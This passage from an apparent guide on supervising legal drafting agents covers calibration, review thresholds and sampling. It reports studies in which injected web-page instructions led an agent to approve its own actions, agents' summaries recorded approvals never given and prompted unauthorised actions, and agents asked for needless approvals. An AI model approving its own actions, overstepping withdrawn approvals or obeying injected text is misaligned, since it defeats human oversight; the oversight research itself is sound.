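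A simpler method is to use stated confidence, where the software asks the model how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the answer is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) tested 11 models on reasoning tasks. On average they were overconfident, especially on hard tasks, but they were underconfident on the easiest. A law firm that relied on stated confidence to choose documents for review would therefore send reviewers too many easy reminders and too few difficult letters.

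The software can also generate the same letter five times and compare the facts in each draft. If three drafts charge interest from 3 April and two from 4 March, somebody should check the date. This catches guesses that vary between drafts, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) reused 300 AI-written summaries of court rulings that earlier researchers had labelled by whether two AI answers agreed. Because agreement doesn't prove accuracy, they checked all 300 by hand and could confirm only 42 as accurate.

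### Does 99% mean 99%?

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. The table shows an invented record of 1,000 letters before action that a solicitor has checked for harmful errors.

| Stated confidence | Letters | Letters without a harmful error | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 582 | 97% | 2 points |
| 95% | 300 | 270 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20 points |

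*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes expected calibration error as the standard measure. It averages the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more letters, and comes to 4.7 points here. Errors of this size matter because the review threshold for a letter before action was only 2.6% in the earlier example. A firm that trusted the 99% figure would send 600 letters unread, believing the risk was 1%. The real risk is 3%, so a person should read all of them.

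The firm can fix this by treating "99%" as 97%. More refined methods, such as temperature scaling, work in much the same way. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's probabilities using a single number fitted to past results. But calibration alone isn't enough to choose which letters a person should read. A model that gave every letter in the table a 91.2% chance of being fine would be perfectly calibrated, since 912 of the 1,000 are fine, but every letter would have the same score.

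A model with a low overall calibration error can also be poorly calibrated on some kinds of question. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a decision model for European languages, reports a low overall error, but the error ranges from 0.7 to 9.1 points depending on the source of the test questions. It concludes that a new task needs its own calibration, while a new language on a familiar task needs less. A firm that has calibrated its agent on payment reminders therefore can't assume that the calibration holds for particulars of claim.

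One recent test on legal questions had discouraging results for relying on a chatbot's stated confidence. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (early 2026), John, Singh and Panachakel gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score out of 10.

| System | Wrong answers | Wrong answers rated 9 or 10 | Errors caught by reviewing everything below 9 |
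|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 0 |

A confidence cutoff of 9 would have been useless for Meta AI. The test had only sixty problems, and the prompt told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised their confidence.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, ran a much larger test on American case law to see whether models pick an answer even when none fits. Each of 5,314 questions asked which of five holdings (a court's rulings on a point of law) a cited case stood for. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions.

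Demir also tested four decision models, a type of product launched in September 2026 that gives a probability for each option and writes no text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding on 30% of the questions that had no right answer, but it also abstained on 26% of those that had one. Demir then trained Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for a firm to run on its own computers, to imitate Jev's probabilities. About 90 minutes of training cut its calibration error from 50.4 points to 2.5, so a firm could get usable confidence scores without sending client papers to an outside service. The trained model was well calibrated but still right only 64% of the time.

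### Why many safe statements make a risky letter

Small risks add up across the facts in a letter, as they did across the criteria in Harvey's long tasks. The plumber's letter before action contains perhaps twelve facts that matter, such as the names, the invoice number, the dates and the sum. If each is 99.5% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all twelve are right is 0.995¹², or about 94.2%. The 5.8% risk of an error is more than twice the 2.6% threshold, even though the average confidence is 99.5%. To get below the threshold, each fact would have to be about 99.8% likely to be right.

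Errors often share a cause, which usually makes the overall risk lower than if they were independent. But the overall risk can't be lower than the risk of the least certain fact or higher than the sum of the twelve risks. This letter's risk is therefore between 0.5% and 6%, whether or not the errors are independent, and a cautious firm would use the sum.

The effect is much larger in a court brief. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. In GPT-5.1's drafts, 6.57% of the citations referred to no real case or gave a real case the wrong name. At that rate, a brief with ten citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one bad one, if the errors are independent. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, but the study found no steady improvement from one generation to the next. The newer models also cited more cases per document, so each brief had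 more chances to contain a bad citation.

### Choosing a cut-off from past documents

Selective prediction means letting the system act only when its confidence passes a cut-off. The share of documents that the agent then sends unread is called coverage, and the error rate among them is called selective risk. Lonkar warns that accuracy among the accepted documents means little without the coverage, since a system can look very accurate by sending nearly everything to a person. A firm can choose its cut-off like this:

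1. Collect past documents of one kind and have a lawyer mark which ones contain a harmful error.
2. Score them with the same signals that the agent will use in practice.
3. Put some of them aside for a final test.
4. On the rest, find the lowest cut-off that keeps errors in unread documents within the firm's limit.
5. Try that cut-off once on the documents put aside, and record the coverage, the remaining serious errors and the reviewers' workload.

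Lawyers have to label documents that the model was confident about as well as the doubtful ones. A firm that already has a gate will mostly have labels for documents that the gate stopped, which reveal little about the ones it let through. The final test is also valid only once. If the firm tries ten cut-offs on the test documents and keeps the best, that cut-off's result will be partly due to luck.

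Luck affects the fourth step too, and conformal risk control adds a margin for it. Suppose the firm accepts at most a 1% chance that the next letter goes out unread with a harmful error in it. It has n labelled letters, and at a given cut-off, k of them would have gone out unread with an error. The method chooses the lowest cut-off at which:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 1%

The extra 1 in the numerator covers the worst case for the next letter. With 999 past letters, k can be at most nine. With only 50, even a perfect record gives 1/51, or about 2%, so a person has to keep reading every letter. The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, because a person then reads more of the letters.

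The guarantee is an average over all letters, including those that people read. If the agent sends half of them unread, a 1% error rate overall could mean a 2% error rate among the unread ones. A firm that wants to limit the error rate for unread letters alone can use a related method called Learn Then Test, which keeps a cut-off only if past letters provide strong statistical evidence that its error rate is low enough. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) applies this method to financial documents that software approves automatically, with a separate limit for each type of field. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) also limits its guarantees to the cases that the system accepts. The rest go to a fallback, such as a human reviewer.

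### When new documents stop resembling old ones

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a paper on predicting court judgments, notes that conformal guarantees require exchangeability. This means that if the firm shuffled the new documents in with the labelled ones, there should be no statistical sign of which were new.

A new court rule can make the confidence cut-off unreliable overnight. Suppose the agent's letters give individual customers 30 days to reply, as the rules require, and a new rule makes it 45, so every letter that gives 30 days is now wrong. The model's confidence doesn't drop, because every example it has seen gives 30 days. The old labels also still mark those letters as correct, so the cut-off lets them all through without review.

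The Indian test also found that chatbots stayed confident when their accuracy fell. Ten of its problems involved specific performance (a court order to carry out a contract), which a 2018 amendment had changed. The three chatbots answered 50% to 70% of these correctly, compared with 72% to 92% of the other problems, but their average confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10. Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, where the amended law requires 30 days' notice. John and colleagues suspect that the large number of older judgments outweighed the new statute, though their test couldn't confirm the cause.

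The agent's calibration may not hold for a new type of client. Suppose the firm calibrated it on invoices between businesses and then takes on a nursery that needs to collect unpaid fees from parents. The debtors are now individuals, so different rules on interest and notice may apply, and the contract may be a form that a parent signed three years ago. The model's confidence might fall because the documents are unfamiliar, but the firm can't count on that.

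When a rule changes, somebody has to tell the system, because its scores may not change. The firm can require a person to review every affected document until its lawyers have labelled enough new ones. Software can help more when a client is new, by measuring how much the client's documents differ from earlier ones. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* compares each page with past layouts and uses the result in both its confidence estimate and its error guarantee.

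### Checks against outside records

Confidence scores come from a model's own reading of the file. An external check compares the letter with something other than that reading, so it can catch an error even when the model's confidence score is high.

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Software looks up each case in a database | A real case that doesn't support the argument |
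| Sums | Code recalculates the debt and interest from the accounts | A wrong entry in the accounts |
| Deadlines | Code counts the days under a stored rule | A rule that nobody has updated |
| Recipient and matter | Code compares the address and invoice number with the client file | An old address in the file |
| Client's instructions | Code compares any offer with the recorded limit | An instruction that nobody recorded |

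An automated check needs its own source of data. If the model misreads a date and the code uses that date to check the interest in a letter, it will confirm the wrong amount. If the code takes the date from the accounting system instead, the two amounts will differ and the letter will be stopped. A failed check should stop a letter however confident the model is, and a check that can't run, perhaps because a database is down, should count as a failure.

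AI agents can do some of the citation checking that a simple lookup can't. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and asked AI agents with access to legal databases to find them. The best agent, running on GPT-5, found 84.4% of the bad citations. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers are hard to get from public sources. Its F1 score, which combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, was 55.0%. That score and the 84.4% detection rate imply that only about 41% of its warnings were right. About a quarter of the citations in the test were bad, so in an ordinary brief with fewer errors, a larger share of the warnings would be false.

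An agent that raises so many false alarms shouldn't correct a brief on its own. Its flags are still useful to the lawyer, who has to verify every authority anyway and can start with the flagged ones.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model can check things that code can't, such as whether a letter describes the dispute fairly. In Demir's test on the case-law questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone picked a wrong holding in 18.4% of them. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider gave the same one, the rate fell to 9.4%. However, the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

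In the remaining 9.4%, both models picked the same wrong holding. The decision model was wrong on about 27% of questions overall, so if the two models' mistakes had been independent, they would both have been wrong on fewer than 5%. They made the same mistake about twice that often, presumably because some questions mislead any model. In the plumber's case, two models that read dates in the American order will agree that 03/04/2026 means 4 March.

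Using two copies of one model is riskier still. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, a November study of how agents record and request approval, Chu (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 label agents' notes. The copies agreed with each other at 0.82 or above, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less with people, at 0.38 with Chu, who read 60 of the same items, and 0.62 with a second person, who read 30. Chu warns that the copies' close agreement doesn't show that they were accurate.

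Shared blind spots also make a second check less useful. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a harmful error and each of two checks catches 70% of those, with no false alarms. If the checks miss different errors at random, a draft that passes both has about a 0.5% risk of containing a harmful error. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing and the risk is about 1.6%. A firm can estimate where its own checks fall between these cases by running both on its labelled letters and counting the errors that get past both.

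### The agent's own requests for approval

An agent can also decide for itself when to ask. The two studies described here tested general computer tasks, and neither tested legal work.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and handles files for a user. Before each action, an "action guard" checks the label the developer gave that type of action. Uploading a file is labelled as always irreversible, so the user must approve it, while scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the agent goes ahead. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model judges whether to ask the user. The agent would therefore always stop before uploading a claim form to a court portal, but it might not stop before clicking "Send" on an email, because that depends on the model's judgement. A firm can remove that uncertainty by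 labelling every sending action as always irreversible.

One experiment suggests that an agent's requests for help are a poor guide to its mistakes. Mozannar and colleagues gave an agent system 162 general research questions, with another model playing a user who had extra information about each task. The system completed 51.9% of the tasks, compared with 30.3% without the user. It asked for help on only 10%, so most of its failures came without a request. The developers had instructed it to try everything else before asking. They had no data on when an interruption would have been right, so they chose the wording of the instruction by trying the system out. The system also used GPT-4o, which is old by now, so current agents may do better.

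With its safeguards on, the system also resisted all 24 attacks that the researchers tried. With the safeguards off, hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. The approval button therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

Chu studied agents that asked for approval too often. The tasks were invented office and coding jobs, and a permission ledger recorded which actions needed approval. The agents were originally told only that some actions needed approval. Chu changed the prompt to tell them that approval was necessary only where the rules or the user's request required it. Needless requests fell from 278 to 112 in 1,920 runs, while requests for approvals the ledger required barely changed (1,030 and 1,015). A clearer prompt can therefore save reviewers time, but it didn't make the agents better at asking when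 they should. It might also stop an agent from asking about a requirement that nobody had written down, which Chu didn't test. The agents ran on small open models, and the larger models firms use may behave differently.

An agent that works on a matter for weeks replaces its history with a summary when it runs out of room. The same study found that these summaries occasionally recorded an approval that the user had withdrawn or never given. This happened in 0.1% and 1.3% of summaries for the two models in one set of runs. But the agents that inherited these summaries took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs, compared with 7 when Chu replaced the false sentences with filler. If the plumber approves a claim on Monday and cancels it on Wednesday because the customer has paid, the software that controls filing should look up his current decision in a separate record and ignore the agent's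 summary.

### One letter from draft to decision

Suppose the agent drafts the plumber's letter before action on 1 June 2026. The invoice for £2,000 was due on 3 April, and the firm adds interest at 8% a year.

| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gates | Does the law or the firm's policy require a person to read this letter? | No |
| Batch cap | Has somebody read a letter from this template, and is there room under the cap of eight? | Yes |
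| Recipient and matter | Do the address and invoice number match the customer's record? | Yes, this is the right J. Patel |
| Instructions | Does the letter offer anything that the plumber hasn't authorised? | No |
| Deadline | Does the letter give the customer the reply time in the current rules? | Yes |
| Sums | Does the interest match the accounts? | No: the letter claims £39.01 and the code calculates £25.86 |

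The model has misread the due date as 4 March, so the software holds the letter. The agent corrects the date and the interest, and the software runs every check again because the rewrite may have changed something else. This time they all pass, and a second model finds no mismatch between the letter and the invoice.

The score matters only after the letter passes the checks. The model's confidence score is 99%, but in the firm's records, letters with that score were right 97% of the time. Those letters had passed the same checks, so the 3% risk already takes the checks into account. Because this risk is above the 2.6% threshold, the letter goes to a reviewer. The margin is small, and on the earlier figures her review saves £1.40 on average.

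She compares the letter with the file and finds nothing wrong. But if the customer paid £500 in cash last week and the plumber never recorded it in his accounts, the amount demanded is still too high, and only the plumber can correct the error.

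## When is it safe to move from checking everything to checking a sample?

The plumber's letter went to a reviewer because letters with its confidence score had been wrong 3% of the time, just above the 2.6% threshold. Suppose the firm then fixes the way its agent reads dates. The existing error rates were measured on the old version, so a person should keep reading every letter before action until the firm has good evidence that the new version's error rate is below 2.6%. After that, the firm can send most letters unread and check a sample. In *Mazur*, the Court of Appeal accepted sampling for routine work but left the details to the regulators, so the firm has to work out how much evidence is enough.

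### What a clean record proves

If a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen letters and finds no harmful errors, the agent may still make them in other letters. An agent that makes harmful errors in 2% of its letters would produce 100 clean ones about 13% of the time. At 3%, the chance drops to about 5%, so statisticians treat 3% as the 95% upper bound on the agent's error rate.

If all n documents checked are clean, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The chance of n clean documents at error rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ, which is 5% when n × p is about 3. The approximation is good once n is above 30.

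The rule is common in drug safety, where researchers often interpret trials that found no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the trial looked for them. The same question applies to letters, because reviewers can miss errors. If they find only a share d of harmful errors, the bound rises to 3 / (n × d). When d is 0.8, 100 apparently clean letters give an upper bound of 3.75% on the harmful error rate.

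To show that the error rate is below a review threshold t, the firm therefore needs this many clean documents:

n = 3 / (t × d)

With the earlier invented figures, that is about 143 letters before action or 1,350 court claims. For payment reminders, about ten are enough.

The reviewer's detection rate, d, doesn't affect these totals. A lower detection rate makes clean letters weaker evidence, but it also raises the threshold, which is c / (d × N), where c is the cost of a review and N is the average cost of an error that goes out. The two effects cancel, so the number of clean letters needed, n, is 3N / c. If a reviewer catches only 40% of errors, 143 clean letters justify ending her reviews, but they show only that the error rate is below about 5.3%, so the firm shouldn't describe those letters as safe.

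A small firm may never collect enough evidence about court claims. Garfield's users have started fewer than fifty claims a month, so reaching 1,350 would take more than two years even if every claim went to court.

### What happens when a reviewer finds an error

Suppose the last of the 143 letters contains a harmful error. With one error found, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the upper bound rises from 2.6% to about 4.1%. The firm then needs to check about 225 letters in total, with no second error, to bring the bound back to 2.6%.

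| Errors allowed | Letters before action needed | Court claims needed | Chance that an agent with a 0.5% error rate passes the letter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 1,350 | 56% |
| 1 | 225 | 2,135 | 77% |
| 2 | 299 | 2,833 | 88% |

The last column shows the drawback of requiring a perfect record. An agent with a 0.5% error rate, about a fifth of the acceptable rate, would fail the 143-letter test 44% of the time. A longer test that allows an error or two is less likely to fail a good agent, but the firm pays for more reviews.

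The firm has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 143 letters, finds an error and then extends the test to 225, an agent right at the threshold gets two chances to pass. Its chance of passing rises from about 5% to 7%, and further extensions would raise it again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes the same bias among lawyers who test a sample after each round of work until one passes. They are more likely to stop when they draw a lucky sample.

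### How lawyers already sample documents that nobody reads

In civil litigation, each side usually has to give the other its relevant documents, a process called disclosure in England and discovery in the United States. A large company may have millions of emails to search. In 2012 a federal court in New York approved the use of machine learning for this work in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, and lawyers have since used software to select which documents nobody needs to read. They check the results with an elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the documents the software excluded.

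*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) explains the measures with an example involving a million documents. Lawyers call a document "responsive" if it falls within the other side's request.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the software | 55,000 | 45,000 | 100,000 |
| Discarded | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |

- Precision is the share of selected documents that are responsive: 55,000 out of 100,000, or 55%.
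- Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are responsive: 45,000 out of 900,000, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the software selected: 55,000 out of 100,000, or 55%.

In this example, the software missed nearly half of what it was looking for, even though the elusion rate was only 5%. With a scored gate for letters, elusion is the error rate among letters sent unread, and recall is the share of all faulty letters that the gate stopped. A firm that reports only elusion can make a weak gate look strong, because most letters are fine.

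Even a tiny elusion rate can mean many missed documents. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 case published by FindLaw, a company sampled 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents and found two responsive ones. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but at that rate the whole set would contain about 490. The company had produced 54 documents ten days earlier. It probably chose its sample size deliberately. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion within two percentage points at 95% confidence, and the profession developed "an odd fixation" on the number.

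### What the elusion test misses

In June 2026, the American law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. In one, a generative AI tool called Relativity aiR labelled every document, with 18 hours of work from one lawyer. In the other, 24 people spent 1,123 hours reading documents in an order chosen by older machine-learning software. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without knowing how either review had labelled them. Recall measured against his labels was 88% for the AI and 64% for the human team.

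The human team's elusion test had put the team's recall at 100%. Cameron (2026) explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the test sampled only the documents the software had set aside, so it couldn't detect the responsive documents that people had read and wrongly rejected.

Sampling only the documents that lawyers haven't read can greatly overstate recall. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article on the site of ACEDS, an e-discovery association, gives a hypothetical example in which this method puts recall at 76%. The estimate falls to 37% when the sample also includes documents that people have accepted or rejected. The writer, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs, who usually want more documents, but courts in the Uber and insulin-pricing cases also insisted on the wider sample. A firm whose agent sends letters should likewise include some that a person has already approved, or it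 won't learn what its reviewers miss.

The comparison doesn't prove that the AI was better than the human team. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, point out that the two methods did different jobs. A document counted as found by the team only if the older software selected it and a person agreed, while the AI's selections counted without a second check. When people made the final decision in both methods, recall was 64% for the older software and 59.5% for the AI. When the software made the final decision, recall was 97.2% for the older software and 88% for the AI. However, the older method would then probably have required too much human review to be worth the cost.

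Cormack and Grossman's objection to the comparison is sound, although they developed a competing method and recommend it in the same paper. The expert's sample also contained only 73 responsive documents, so the AI's true recall could be anywhere from 78% to 94%. On this one set of documents, generative AI did about as well as conventional review with far less labour.

### What courts require

American courts have begun to accept this use of generative AI. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on 30 June 2026, LinkedIn let Relativity aiR make the final decision on whether each document was responsive, and people checked samples from each category. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs didn't challenge this. They asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, but the judge refused because they hadn't identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn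 had produced. Two days later, in a case involving older software, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as non-responsive.

The parties can also agree on a standard beforehand. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes the July order in *James v. Cerebras*, which requires a 95% confidence level for sampling the discarded set, a maximum elusion rate of 3% and a log of changes to the AI's prompts. A firm whose agent sends documents could adopt a similar rule but would need a lower limit, because 3% is slightly above the example threshold for letters before action and more than ten times the one for court claims.

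### Where the comparison with sent documents fails

Discarded documents stay on the company's own computers, so if the elusion test finds too many relevant ones among them, the lawyers can search again and send the missing documents late. If a review wrongly includes a privileged document, the rules sometimes let the lawyers claw it back. But by the time a reviewer finds a faulty letter before action in the sent folder, it has already frightened the recipient.

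The standard for a document search is also different from the standard for an agent's letters, where nobody would accept a fifth being wrong. American courts expect a reasonable search in proportion to the case, and lawyers often treat a recall of 75% or 80% as enough, although Ahmadia and colleagues warn against any fixed target.

Cameron points out that all the results in the Redgrave comparison are yes-or-no labels, so they provide no evidence about summaries or other drafted text. A letter before action has about a dozen facts to get right, and its worst fault may be something it leaves out. Two solicitors may disagree about whether an omission is harmful. Even with simple labels, the Redgrave expert rejected 61% of the documents the human team had marked as responsive.

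Disclosure also involves a fixed set of documents, which lawyers can sample when the work is finished. A sending agent keeps producing new letters, so last month's sample is evidence about next month's letters only if the agent and its cases stay much the same. In disclosure, an opponent's lawyers can also question the sampling, whereas a customer who gets a payment reminder won't know that any sampling took place.

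Disclosure is therefore a good precedent for letting software decide which documents people don't read, provided somebody samples the results. It doesn't show what error rate is acceptable in a letter the firm has sent.

### A sampling plan for a sending agent

As with calibration, the firm should keep separate counts for each type of document and for large groups within a type, such as letters to businesses and letters to individuals.

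Software should choose the sample at random from the finished documents, because the 3/n bound holds only for a random sample. A busy reviewer would probably pick short letters, and if she took the first ten documents each morning, she might see only one client's invoices.

Unusual matters, such as those with new clients, large sums or customers who have disputed the debt, need extra sampling. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 letters are routine and 100 are unusual. A reviewer reads 90 routine letters and finds no errors, then reads 50 unusual ones and finds four with errors. Combining the samples gives an error rate of 2.9%, which is too high because unusual letters make up over a third of the sample but only a tenth of all letters. Weighting each group by its share of all letters gives an estimate of 0.8%. But the estimated error rate for unusual letters is 8%, so a person should read all of them,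 even when the overall rate is low.

A second person should check part of the sample without knowing what the first reviewer or the software concluded. The Redgrave researchers showed their expert the AI's reasoning on 151 close calls that he had marked as non-responsive. He changed his mind on ten and moved six more to "borderline". He may have been right, but nobody tested whether the AI's reasoning had corrected his mistakes or only persuaded him. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend doing the first pass blind, revealing the original labels when rechecking disagreements, and logging every changed decision.

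*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, used a language model to screen studies for relevance. An engineer who couldn't see the model's decisions rechecked a random sample of 322 studies and agreed with it on 91.4%. The model had wrongly excluded two of the 53 studies the engineer considered relevant (3.8%), but with so few relevant studies, the true rate could be as high as 13%.

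Blind second review also lets the firm estimate the first reviewer's detection rate. If the second reviewer finds ten harmful errors and the first had found seven of them, the rate is roughly 70%. The estimate will be too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The firm can also plant a few known errors in drafts and count how many the reviewer finds, as long as the software can't send those drafts.

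Finally, the firm needs a written rule for returning to full review. Without one, a partner who likes the savings can dismiss each error as a one-off. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 randomly chosen letters a month and catches 80% of harmful errors.

| Return to full review after | Chance of a needless return in a month, at an error rate of 0.5% | Chance of noticing within a month that the rate has risen to 5% |
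|---|---|---|
| One error | 18% | 87% |
| Two errors | 2% | 60% |

Returning to full review after a single error would interrupt a good agent about twice a year, but waiting for two would miss a tenfold rise in errors in four months out of ten. A sensible compromise is to read every letter from the same template after the first error, until somebody finds the cause, and to read everything after the second. Some errors, such as sending a client's confidential file to the other side, should trigger full review the first time, as should a confirmed complaint about an error that the sample missed.

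### Why a new model, prompt or template restarts the count

The 143 clean letters are evidence only about the system that wrote them. If the firm replaces the model, the new one may read dates perfectly but leave out invoices, and nobody could detect that from the old letters. The same is true of a new prompt or template. Ahmadia and colleagues say that a new validation may be necessary when the prompt, the model or the mix of documents changes substantially. For an agent that sends letters, it is safer to assume a new validation is necessary unless the change clearly can't affect their content, as with a new logo.

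This makes the figure for court claims even harder to reach. A small firm would need two years or more to collect 1,350 clean claims, and its supplier would probably change the model several times in that period. The firm should therefore plan to have a person read every claim indefinitely. It should also ask the supplier to fix the model version and announce any changes, because an unannounced change could make the count worthless without anyone at the firm knowing.

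A restart doesn't have to take months. The firm can give the new version the files from 143 old matters and have a solicitor check the drafts without sending them. It should leave out any files the developers used to improve the prompt, since the new version would do better on those than on fresh ones. Because this tests only the drafting, and not whether the new version will send a letter to the wrong J. Patel or file a claim twice, a person should still watch the first real batches go out.

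### Does sampling find errors too late?

One objection to sampling is that it finds an error only after somebody has received it. If a reviewer reads one letter in ten and catches 80% of the errors in those she reads, she finds 8% of all harmful errors. On average, 11 or 12 harmful errors go out before she finds her first, at a cost of about £5,500 on the earlier figures. If the errors are independent, that average is the same for a good agent as for a bad one, though the bad agent reaches it sooner.

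The usual reply is to hold the letters briefly and send them in small batches. Suppose the agent prepares eight letters before action, the earlier cap on a batch, and the software holds them while a reviewer reads two. If a faulty template has spoiled all eight, she has a 96% chance of noticing before any are sent. Reading two letters costs £20, compared with £80 for all eight. The hold helps only if she reads them before it ends, so the software should release the batch when she has finished, not on a timer.

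But if only one of the eight letters is wrong, she has just a 20% chance of catching it. Small batches limit the damage from a shared fault but do little about isolated mistakes. For those, the firm relies on the threshold, which allows some wrong letters to go out.

The person who receives the wrong letter never agreed to this trade-off. If the firm also counts the £1,400 that an error costs the recipient in the earlier example, it needs about 458 clean letters instead of 143 before it can start sampling.

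## Does human approval catch the errors, and is the approved document the one sent?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of harmful errors and that the software then sends exactly what she approved. In the experiments described here, people caught between 14% and 84% of known errors, depending on what they were checking, what the screen showed them and how many requests they had already answered. Even a careful approval gives little protection if the agent can change the letter afterwards or send it by another route.

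### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, often because checking it takes effort. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, describes how this bias leads people to accept wrong information from the AI and to overlook problems the AI missed. A solicitor might accept a wrong due date because the plumber's letter looks professional, or never ask about a second unpaid invoice because the agent didn't mention one.

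Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about the company's coding agent, says that people who have to click "approve" many times eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. A finance team may read its first payment reminder carefully but approve the hundredth without reading it closely.

A single missed error doesn't prove that either of these was the cause. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), an article on the European Union's AI law, notes that establishing a psychological bias usually takes several data points. A solicitor who misses a wrong date may have trusted the agent too much, or she may just have misread it, as she could with a trainee's letter. To find out, the firm would have to compare how often she misses the same kinds of errors in the agent's letters and in letters that people drafted.

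### How many defects legal reviewers find

The closest legal experiment to the plumber's claim comes from Los Angeles, where the Superior Court manually reviews up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment on debts. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students real files from companies that buy unpaid debts and asked them to decide whether each file met seven legal requirements. After 80 minutes of training, the students had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with an AI assistant, which recommended an answer on each requirement and highlighted the passages it relied on.

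| Defect | Times it appeared | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date missing, unproven or too old | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address missing or unproven | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Request asks for more than the original claim | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance missing or unproven | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Gap in the proof of who owns the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) |

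The counts are calculated from the published percentages. Some files went to several students, so these aren't 89 separate defects, and the researchers warn that some differences come from only one or two cases. Students with the assistant were also about a quarter faster. They followed some of its wrong recommendations on points that students working alone got right, but caught most of its mistakes.

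The students also raised many false alarms. Those working alone rejected 18% of the files that had no fatal defect, compared with 9% for those with the assistant. A reviewer who rejects almost everything will have a high detection rate, so a firm should measure false alarms as well as detection.

These results are close to the assumed 80%, but the students had a checklist and plenty of time. The court's lawyers spend about four minutes on a file that averages 55 pages. The court rejected none of the 92 sampled requests under these requirements, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Six is too few to estimate the court's catch rate reliably, since reviewers who catch 39% of such defects would miss all six about 5% of the time. Still, the plumber's firm would be unwise to rely on a court to catch what its reviewers miss.

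The experiment is good evidence about how well people find defects in debt cases with and without AI advice. It is only indirect evidence about how well they would check an agent's letter, because it didn't test drafts from an agent that sends documents.

### Errors that reading doesn't reveal

Even experienced lawyers can miss AI errors. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes a murder case in the Australian state of Victoria in which a King's Counsel, a senior barrister, relied on judgments that AI had made up and apologised to the court. A database search would have exposed the fake judgments. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), American public defenders said that misleading summaries and interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One said that AI research products cited cases for principles the cases didn't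 contain, which the defender had discovered only by reading them.

Omissions are even harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that nothing in a draft points to what is absent, so a reviewer can find a missing authority or fact only by redoing the work. On this view, reading the output can't be an adequate review even in principle. That is persuasive for legal research, where nobody has a complete list of the cases an argument should mention. But it is too pessimistic for a debt letter, because software can list every unpaid invoice in the accounts and show the reviewer which ones the letter leaves out.

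The evidence from medical notes is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up appointments, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians presumably remember much of what happened in the appointment, just as the plumber knows what work he did, whereas a solicitor reading his letter has only the file. The review also says that omissions may be particularly difficult to spot in medical notes too.

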